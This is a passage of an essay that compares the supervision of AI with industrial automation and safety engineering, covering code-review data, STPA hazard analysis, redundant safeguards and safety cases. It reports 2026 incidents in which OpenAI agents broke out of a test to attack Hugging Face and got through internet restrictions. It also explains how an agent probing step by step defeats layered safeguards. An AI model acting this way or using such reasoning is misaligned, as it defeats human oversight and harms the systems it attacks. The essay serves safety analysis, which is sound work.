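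- The system's biases are hard to see, and people who have seen its recommendation tend to look for reasons to agree with it.
- Fluent language removes signs, such as the source of a claim, that would help people decide how far to trust it.

Her evidence about self-knowledge is especially relevant to supervision. A review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to objective measures of it. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46 per cent believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency. Supervisors' own reports are therefore a poor test of whether they are paying enough attention.

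### What happened when code changes doubled

Software companies now provide the best measurements of people supervising AI at work. Developers submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

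The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this rise. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased pull requests by 46 per cent. By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI.

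The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The total has tripled, so percentages alone don't show how the counts changed. This table converts them into counts for every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming the percentages and the total have the same starting point.

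| Pull requests | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved or otherwise reviewed by people without comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

On these figures, people commented on more code than before, but the amount of code that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. This looks more like a shortage of reviewing time than the boredom of control-room work. Reviewers may approve code without comment after reading it carefully, so comment counts don't measure exactly how much scrutiny was lost.

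Reviewers also scrutinised AI code. Pull requests attributed to AI drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

The quality measures used by He and colleagues did not get worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would not detect a fault that takes a year to appear or a program that its developers no longer understand. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited AI tools and many new projects.

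Code review is under similar pressure in some open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little or no ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas the pattern was the reverse for work done without AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that human review comments per line of code fell as output increased in leading open-source AI projects.

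### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Counting reviews doesn't show whether reviewers find mistakes. To test whether they do, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed.

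Participants easily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. For example, a program meant to average exam marks might ignore any mark of zero. Given 50, 60 and 70, it would correctly return 60. Only a test that includes a zero could expose the fault, such as 0, 50 and 100, for which the program would return 75 instead of 50.

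In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues with 12 regular AI users, one participant reported looking through little of an agent's work "unless it is not working". Others deliberately chose not to check unimportant work, which can be a sensible use of time. But some participants noticed a lapse in their own checking only after the AI had made an obvious mistake.

Asking people to approve every action may make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly let an agent continue stop paying close attention to what they approve.

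There is also some evidence of lost skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding and their ability to read code and find faults in it, without making them significantly faster on average. The developers were still learning, so the results bear most directly on Bainbridge's worry about the generation that never did the work by hand. That worry matters more if, as some writers predict, more jobs come to consist of controlling AI.

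All this evidence has gaps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) objects that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The experiment with silent defects used such a task, though the researchers knew exactly which defects the participants had missed. At the software company, the work was real, but nobody had a complete list of the defects.

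### Why Bainbridge's argument still applies

Most comparisons between old machines and trained models depend on the two sharing some mechanism. Bainbridge's argument applies without one, because the problems it describes come from human attention, memory and practice. A person supervising a coding agent has the same kind of attention as one who supervised a chemical plant. By Hesse's test, the analogy is strong, provided that the work makes similar demands.

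Someone reviewing AI-written code can put a change aside until tomorrow, whereas a pilot supervising an autopilot cannot stop the aircraft to think. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But a reviewer whose workload has doubled is under time pressure even if no single change is urgent.

People can also miss AI mistakes that are frequent. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 attempts that ran to completion, the person and agent together got ten wrong. The participants were new to this agent and were doing three tasks at once, so the error rate is weak evidence about experienced users.

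### Where the comparison weakens

A plant operator sees readings and alarms, while someone supervising an AI agent can also read the agent's written account of its work. This seems to meet one of Bainbridge's requirements, that a computer under detailed human supervision should make decisions by methods the operator can follow. But a sensible account can also mislead the supervisor. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

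The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people who missed one with the old display. These figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they are a reason not to judge an explanation by how confident it makes people feel.

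Alarms are also harder to build for AI. Engineers can set an alarm for a boiler because they know what pressure is safe. A coding agent's tests work like alarms, but they detect only the faults somebody thought to test for, and a false statement in a report may set off no alarm. Earlier automation could also hide faults. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault until the fault is out of control, though in her example it eventually shows in the readings.

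The biggest change is that another model can check the work. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored after half an hour, so Bainbridge's point about vigilance does not apply to it, but her question about who notices a broken alarm still does. Suppose an AI writes 100 faulty changes, and an AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of ordinary programming mistakes. If all the faults are of that kind, 20 get through. If half of them instead come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and 10 of the others, so 60 get through. A company that had tested the reviewer only on ordinary programming mistakes would still expect 20.

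People can still check a sample or the doubtful cases, but a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much they will need to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

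Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the people at AI laboratories as well. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on that research. If a quarter of all projects would fail such an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

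Such audits would give researchers a reason to keep the knowledge that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. They would also slow the work, because people would have to spend time understanding what the AI produced. Reviewers at the software company already lacked that time.

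## Industrial safety methods applied to AI

Reviewers at the software company ran short of time because an executive had set a target for output. If they had let a dangerous fault through, the target would have been one of its causes, along with the code. For decades, researchers who study industrial accidents have looked for causes in how organizations are run. Writers on AI borrow mainly from two of them, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Nancy Leveson.

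### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts with the nuclear power station at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied its steam generators with water stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left their valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened and then stuck, so cooling water escaped. A lamp in the control room went out because the current holding the valve open was off, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. They were misled about how much water the system held and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

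Wiener's example of the lift door applies exactly to the lamp, which showed what the valve should have done instead of what it did. But Perrow thought better lamps would not permanently prevent such accidents. He blamed the plant's interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity meant that its parts could affect one another in ways that nobody had planned and that operators could not quickly understand. Tight coupling meant that one event led to the next with little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait.

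Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. He called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from the system's structure. He also thought extra safety devices could make things worse by adding interactions. He advised abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but keeping most other risky technologies and improving them.

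A group of AI agents that share tools, files and messages is plausibly both complex and tightly coupled. But Perrow's theory gives no rate of accidents, and a plant with a clean record can always be counted as one that hasn't had its accident yet. Other researchers studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which also have both properties but have few serious accidents, and credited training, spare capacity and prompt reporting of mistakes.

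### Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control

Leveson, who works at MIT, accepts that accidents can happen without any broken part, but she thinks engineers can do more to prevent them than Perrow allowed. The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 was probably such an accident. The investigators' most probable explanation was that the lander's legs jolted its sensors while unfolding, and the software treated the jolt as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software had both worked as specified.

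In the early 2000s Leveson proposed a model of accidents that treats safety as a property of the whole system, as Shalaleh Rismani and co-authors explain in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). Every system has safety constraints, such as "the engines must not stop before the lander is on the ground". Controllers enforce these constraints by giving commands and receiving feedback. A controller may be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator, so the kind of feedback loop that connects a thermostat to a room also exists at each level of an organisation. Each controller relies on a process model, which is its current picture of the thing it controls. This picture can be wrong, as it was at Three Mile Island, where the operators believed that an open valve was closed.

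Leveson attributes accidents to control that fails to enforce a constraint. Engineers find her explanation easier to use than Perrow's because a company can use it to work out where to look for missing control, rather than which technologies to avoid.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give an example of an AI system that went wrong although no part failed. An American healthcare model selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because of inequalities in the health system, Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this. The developers had worried about bias, but they did not see that they had introduced it by using cost as a proxy for illness.

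### System safety for AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology listed Leveson's main lessons and their implications for AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Reliable components are not enough to make a system safe, so developers should look for hazards in the whole system. Operators' surroundings lead to their errors, so designers and users need compatible understandings of what the system does. Systems also drift towards greater risk while in use, so organisations need audits and other feedback. The software company fits this pattern of drift, since its share of unreviewed code nearly tripled without anyone choosing that.

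In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" (2023), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Dobbe compared a well-known list of technical safety problems with failures of AI systems in real use. They argued that the technical descriptions missed much of what had gone wrong, including decisions by the people who built and deployed the systems. "AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms" (2025) makes the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a research review by a large panel of experts.

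Rismani and her co-authors tried Leveson's method on a linear regression, a reinforcement learning system and a generative model. They found that its main steps still applied with a few adaptations. One difficulty is that people often disagree about which outputs of an AI system count as harmful, whereas engineers agree that a crashed aircraft is unsafe.

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the question of risk "from AI" in itself, which is too sweeping. The design of the test helped cause the break-in at Hugging Face, but so did the model's behaviour, which developers have reason to study directly.

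### A hazard analysis of an agent with access to files

Leveson's method is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Suppose a company has an AI agent that tidies its shared files and can read, copy, move and delete them. A manager approves the agent's plan each morning, and a backup program copies every file at 2 a.m.

**The first step is to state the loss and the hazard.** The loss is that the company no longer has records it cannot replace. The hazard is a state that can lead to this loss, in which the agent has deleted the only usable copy of a file. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the agent must never delete the only usable copy of a file.

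The second step is to draw the control structure. The manager controls the agent through permissions and approvals, and receives its summaries. The agent controls the file store through commands, and receives lists of files and the backup program's log. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that an AI agent can count as a controller in such a diagram, just as a person or a team can.

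**Step 3: find the unsafe commands.** *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists the four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "delete", they might be:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | Old customer data stays in a folder that everyone can open, which is a second hazard |
| The agent gives it, and this causes the hazard | The only copy of a contract goes because its name looks like a duplicate's |
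| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | At 5 p.m. the agent deletes a file that somebody saved at 10 a.m., before any backup |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | A clean-up of one folder carries on into the next |

**Step 4 is to explain how each could happen.** For the file from 10 a.m., the log shows "backup complete", which is true of the backup made at 2 a.m. The agent's instructions allow it to delete anything with a backup, and it treats every file as having one. The manager sees a summary that describes all the files as backed up, and approves the plan. The backup program worked, the log was accurate and the manager followed the procedure, but the company has lost the file.

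The company could improve the agent's instructions, but it would then depend on the agent following them every time. A stronger remedy is to have the file store keep deleted files for 30 days and deny the agent permission to permanently erase those files. This works even if nobody knows why the agent deleted a file. A second constraint can limit the damage once something has gone wrong. For example, after 100 deletions in an hour, the store might block any more until a person has checked them.

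Delay matters here, as it did with the heater. If the agent deletes 20 files a second and an alert takes 30 minutes to reach anyone, the agent can delete 36,000 files before anyone knows. The 100-file limit would stop it after five seconds.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger analysis of a coding agent inside an imaginary AI laboratory, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents did not name anyone with the authority to pause or restrict the system. They named someone who could temporarily expand its deployment before an audit, but no one who could similarly reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that laboratories may have filled these gaps without saying so publicly.

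They also admit that other analysts could derive a different list of hazards from the same documents. STPA produces no probabilities, so a company that has found 50 gaps still has to decide which to close first.

### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for controlling AI with existing methods. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

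They doubt that making a model well aligned will be enough, and they also reject human approval of every action, which they expect to become a rubber stamp or to lose out to cheaper, less safe systems. In between they see many other methods, which the file agent can illustrate:

| Method | Use with the file agent | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Testers try the agent on copied files before release and every few months | The copies lack the case that causes trouble |
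| Monitoring | Software alerts a person to unusual deletions | The alert comes too late |
| Fail-safe | If the approval system stops working, the agent can only read | The fault leaves the approval system running |
| Circuit breaker | Deletion stops after 100 files in an hour | The agent deletes the 50 that matter most |
| Least privilege | The agent can reach only the folders its task needs | The task needs the sensitive folders |
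| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that the store keeps every deleted file for 30 days | The agent overwrites a file instead of deleting it |

Formal verification, in the last row, can rule out violations of a property for every possible input, but only if somebody has specified that property. Engineers can apply it far more easily to the software around a large model than to the model itself, because nobody has a full specification for the model.

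Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future of work with what followed industrialisation. Most jobs once consisted of manual labour. As machines took it over, factory workers moved to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them. The history shows that work can change this much, but it is weaker evidence that people will supervise AI successfully. Factory machines repeat motions their makers chose, and Bainbridge found that people supervise even these machines badly.

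"AI as Normal Technology" supports its optimism about market forces and regulation with the example of self-driving cars. Waymo had a cautious safety culture and did well, while Uber's lax unit and the more aggressive Cruise did badly. The paper suggests that poor safety partly caused the bad results, since Cruise lost its licence. It gives social media as a case where market forces and regulators did not have this effect, because the harm was hard to trace to a product.

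The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to "AI as Normal Technology" in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). One of its main objections was that doctors and other people in consequential jobs already consult chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve a system. Slow official adoption therefore gives less protection than the original essay assumes.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of that group, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". The two sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure, and that if somebody soon built and deployed AI that could do almost everything people can do, it would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor continued to doubt that this would happen soon. The essay therefore presents its control methods together with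 a forecast, but someone who rejects the forecast can still think the methods worth using.

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation in the original essay that the risks would come mainly from deploying AI, rather than developing it, has held up poorly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI, so slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks offered no protection.

### Reactors and space probes

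Yudkowsky and Soares take their engineering comparisons from projects with little room for error. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use nuclear reactors to show what happens when a process is fast, feeds on itself and has a narrow safety margin.

Each fission in a reactor releases neutrons, which can cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. At k = 1, the power is steady. With uranium-235, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are released late, typically by several seconds, and the rest almost at once. When k is between 1 and about 1.0065, the reaction needs the late neutrons to keep growing, so it grows slowly. At 1.001, the power takes roughly a minute to double, so operators can control it.

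When k is above 1.0065, the reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone, without delayed ones. If k is 1.0075 and each generation of prompt neutrons takes a ten-thousandth of a second, the prompt neutrons multiply by 1.0075 × 0.9935, or about 1.00095, ten thousand times a second. If nothing intervened, the power would grow more than ten-thousandfold in one second. The difference in k between the two cases is less than one per cent.

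At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button as the reactor was becoming unstable. Its control rods had graphite ends, which displaced water as the rods went in and at first strengthened the reaction. A safety device thus contributed to the explosion, as Perrow would have expected.

Physicists can measure a reactor's neutron multiplication factor, k, and know at what value it becomes dangerous, but nobody has found a corresponding number for AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this ignorance a further reason for fear. It also limits the comparison, because the reactor illustrates the danger of a narrow safety margin but is not evidence that AI has one. Engineers have since relied on reactor designs in which heating weakens the reaction, which helps prevent a runaway. Leveson's approach recommends removing hazards through design in this way where possible, but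 no one has an equivalent for a large model.

A space probe can develop faults that nobody can reach to repair. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a propellant leak, which a mechanic on Earth might have fixed by replacing a valve. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would pose a similar problem, because its developers could test and correct it only while it was too weak to resist them, and it would face the conditions that mattered after that point.

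Engineers can repair some space probes remotely as long as the radio link survives. In 2024, they restored Voyager 1, more than 24 billion kilometres away, by moving code out of a failed section of its memory. But in 1982, engineers permanently lost contact with the Viking 1 lander when new instructions for charging its batteries overwrote data it needed to point its antenna at Earth. The comparison between probes and AI therefore depends much more on whether people keep a working means of correcting a model than on the fact that they cannot physically repair it.

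### Whether people can learn from the failure

Both sides argue from engineering history and expect AI systems to fail. They disagree about whether people will survive the failures and be able to correct the next design.

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that learns from accidents. In the Straits Times article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said that modern accident investigations aim to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, without assigning blame. He also warned AI companies not to wait for a catastrophe before setting up similar arrangements, because aviation had learned through accidents.

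Whether people can make a technology safe by learning from its accidents depends heavily on the share of accidents that nobody survives. Suppose a technology has 100 hidden faults, and people discover each only when it causes an accident. If one accident in 1,000 kills everyone, the chance of surviving all 100 is about 90 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰). If one in 20 does, the chance is about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). Narayanan and Kapoor in effect assume a share near one in 1,000 for AI of the foreseeable future. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the first serious failure of an AI more capable than people would probably kill everyone.

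The incidents of 2026 do not settle this. OpenAI survived the July break-in, investigated it and rebuilt much of its research system, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI had learned from the first escape, but not enough to prevent a second within about two months.

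### What a second safeguard adds

Engineers who cannot make one safeguard perfect often add another. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a shared power supply. The shared failures alone occur at a rate of:

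0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

A shared cause disables both safeguards once in 20,000 uses, fifty times the rate in the first calculation. The chance that both fail separately adds less than one in a million. A third safeguard would cut the independent figure to one in a billion, but if the same cause disables all three, the total stays near one in 20,000. Reducing the proportion of failures that are shared from 5 to 1 per cent helps much more, bringing the total to about one in 90,000.

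The Fukushima nuclear plant had more than a dozen emergency generators, but a single tsunami disabled nearly all of them in 2011. Kroll and colleagues criticise risk estimates that multiply the failure rates of individual parts, partly because the rates often come from the manufacturer and assume proper maintenance.

A second copy of a model is a poor safeguard against the first copy's failures, because both have the same parameters and may miss the same fault. If one copy fails once in 1,000 uses and the second shares 90 per cent of those failures, the pair fails about once in 1,100 uses. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, since they learn from much of the same text. A developer can measure the overlap by giving both models the same known faults and counting how many both miss, but the result applies only to the kinds of fault tested.

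A small chance of failure also matters more at scale. If a developer launches 20,000 agents and each has a one in 20,000 chance of getting past both safeguards, the developer should expect about one to get through.

All these figures are based on the assumption that failures happen by chance, but an agent searching for a way out can try one approach after another and keep whatever works. Suppose one approach in 1,000 gets past the first safeguard and one in 1,000 gets past the second. An agent that had to beat both at once would need about a million tries on average. If it can beat the first and then start on the second from there, the average numbers of tries add instead of multiplying, so it needs only about 2,000.

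Detection can restore much of the protection. If each failed attempt has even a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that stops the agent, the chance of it making 1,000 failed attempts unnoticed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. This works only if the agent cannot predict or disable the alarm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack on the assurance process, the checks people rely on to judge safety, is another route to harm.

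### How developers borrow the safety case

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation present this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Offshore oil platforms in Britain have needed one since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument must be defensible, so test results are not enough without an explanation of why they support the conclusion.

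A safety case can also fail. The British air force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but in 2006 one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the document was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports the main technical guidelines:

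- Developers should check training tasks for loopholes and avoid rewarding models that exploit them.
- Automatic graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions from monitors.
- Developers should measure how often models recognise tests, and block a run if the figure passes a set limit.
- They should use their own models to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which training takes place.
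- They should keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- Live monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically and alert a person on call.

Several requirements in OpenAI's proposal act directly on causes of earlier failures. Mowshowitz lists others, including written dissents, approval by senior leaders and the ability to return to an earlier version of the model. He thinks the list would be a great improvement, but doubts that all of it together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on any list of risks, since the dangerous one may be missing. He would count a model's attempt at something harmful as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Aviation's practice of investigating near misses supports this view, because people can learn from a stopped attempt without suffering the damage.

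The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and was applying several layers of protection from training to release. The company wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trained frontier models without live internet access and had its strongest models keep attacking the barriers.

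### Evidence that is still missing

To show with 95 per cent confidence, from trials alone, that an agent in training has less than a one in 20,000 chance of escaping, a developer would need about 60,000 trials without an escape. The trials would also have to represent ordinary training, which is doubtful if the model can recognise them. And the model changes during training, so trials on an earlier version may not apply to a later one. By contrast, engineers can collect data from years of flights by aircraft of much the same design.

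If an agent searches for gaps in its sandbox, having people attack the sandbox gives better information than ordinary trials. If the attackers get out, they have found a real fault. If they don't, the value of that result depends on how skilled they were compared with the next model. The safety case also needs evidence that its layers of protection fail independently, which testing each layer separately cannot provide.

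Barrett and colleagues found that a safety case for a model would help companies that buy access to it argue that their own products are safe, but frontier developers do not provide one. The company with the file agent would have to rely on its own tests and on limits such as the 30-day store.

A safety case persuades outsiders only if they can check it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders wanted every company to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed agreed levels of capability. They proposed to base these levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own figures, but they came from its internal code, and outsiders could not verify them. The proposal also didn't specify who would enforce the limits. A British nuclear plant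 operator must satisfy a regulator that can refuse it a licence, whereas OpenAI's decisions go to its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

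## How alignment writers have used and judged the comparison

AI companies that adopt the safety case are borrowing a method from older industries. Alignment writers also borrow older warnings, and several now present Norbert Wiener as an early writer on their subject, although the founders of AI research tried to distance themselves from him.

### Why AI researchers left cybernetics

John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name a marketing term from the start. The organisers needed a label that covered a range of research problems and appealed to a funder, and they wanted to separate themselves from the cybernetics of Wiener and others. McCarthy later wrote that he had hoped to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or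 argue with him.

The new field also had technical reasons to develop separately from Wiener's work. Symbolic AI, which dominated the field for decades, represents facts as symbols and applies written rules to them. A symbolic heating program might store the statement "the room is cold" and the rule "if the room is cold, light the boiler". Wiener's mathematics dealt with quantities that vary continuously, such as a temperature or the angle of a gun. It gave little help with proving a theorem, because no measurement of a half-finished proof shows how much is left to do.

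### Did Wiener influence alignment research?

Wiener influenced the development of neural networks, which later displaced symbolic AI. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, calls Wiener's application of cybernetics to the brain a direct precursor of today's neural networks. Wiener also brought two pioneers of neural networks, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, to MIT.

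It is harder to show that Wiener's warnings influenced anyone. Yudkowsky published a long plan for a "friendly" AI in 2001, and in 2007 he wrote an essay about a device that grants wishes. If someone asks the device to get their mother far away from a burning building, it may blow up the building and throw her body clear. A reader who followed such discussions online later came across Wiener's 1960 article and was surprised by how much it overlapped with them. That surprise suggests that people in these discussions had not learned the idea from Wiener.

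Wiener took his examples from well-known stories about wishes, so a later writer could reach the same warning without reading him. One reader's surprise, however, doesn't prove that Yudkowsky wasn't influenced by Wiener.

Russell took the title of his 2019 essay from Wiener's sentence about purpose, but his explanation of why a machine would resist being switched off goes beyond anything in Wiener's article. Arbesman, writing as generative AI was spreading, presents *God and Golem, Inc.* as an early discussion of alignment, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* also traces the subject back to Wiener. The evidence suggests that alignment writers mostly found Wiener after they had independently arrived at the same worry.

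### Lloyd and other readers of Wiener

Brockman's *Possible Minds* collects differing judgments of Wiener from people who have read him. In his essay there, "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever", Lloyd credits Wiener with seeing that organisms, brains and societies depend on feedback and information. The engineering that followed produced rockets, robots and automated assembly lines. But Lloyd considers the attempt to extend cybernetics to law, language and society an almost complete failure.

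Lloyd also lists forecasts that Wiener got wrong. In 1950 Wiener thought that artificial limbs controlled by the wearer's nerves were close, but nearly 70 years later they were still at a very early stage. He expected the price of computers to fall only from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands. He predicted chess programs that would look two or three moves ahead, and within half a century a computer beat the world champion. Lloyd adds that Wiener's emphasis on control kept him from imagining innovation that comes from below. This criticism is fair to the 1950 book but less fair to the 1960 article, which is about machines that play in ways their maker did not foresee.

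Lloyd thinks these mistakes show how unreliable technological forecasts are, so people should doubt the singularity, the idea that technical progress will soon become too fast for people to follow. He adds that exponential growth eventually stops, as an atomic explosion does when its fuel runs out. More computing power doesn't guarantee better programs either, and he thinks Microsoft Word has been getting worse since 1995. Finally, machines that learn need many examples and often a teacher, so he says educating them is as hard and slow as educating teenagers.

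The argument from bad forecasts is weaker than Lloyd suggests, because the errors went both ways. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon was far too hopeful when he predicted that machines would do any human work within 20 years, but Wiener underestimated computers. The comparison with teenagers also leaves out copying. Developers can run thousands of copies of a trained model, while every teenager has to learn from the beginning.

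Lloyd reassured readers that the harmful programs on computer networks were mostly mindless malware. That is out of date, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 divided up research and assigned one another tasks. Doubts about superintelligence do not undermine Wiener's warning, which requires only a machine that acts faster than its operator can check.

Other contributors disagree about whether Wiener worried too much or too little. The roboticist Rodney Brooks fears that the present situation is "much more pernicious" than even Wiener's "worst imagined fears". The historian David Kaiser finds many of the central arguments in Wiener's book closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first.

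The philosopher Daniel Dennett writes that people need "intelligent tools", not artificial conscious agents. If developers followed his advice, AI might stay closer to the lathe than to Wiener's slave. But a system can act on its own without being conscious. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, for example, and people could see that without settling whether the agents were conscious.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, proposes a law that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. Deep Blue is an awkward case for this law because it played better chess than any person, yet its builders could explain every number in it. Dyson could reply that playing chess well isn't enough to count as intelligent behaviour, but then his law depends heavily on how he defines intelligence.

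### What remains of cybernetics

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Cybernetics* (1996), described cybernetics as a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others". He allowed that it had spread about a dozen useful ideas, but objected that it had no subject of its own. If it studies all abstract machines, it is the same as dynamics or the theory of computation. If it studies communication and control, it has to cover animals, machines and societies, which work very differently in detail. They share only very general features, such as the need for some channel to carry information. He added that animals sometimes control their movements without feedback, as a snake does when it strikes.

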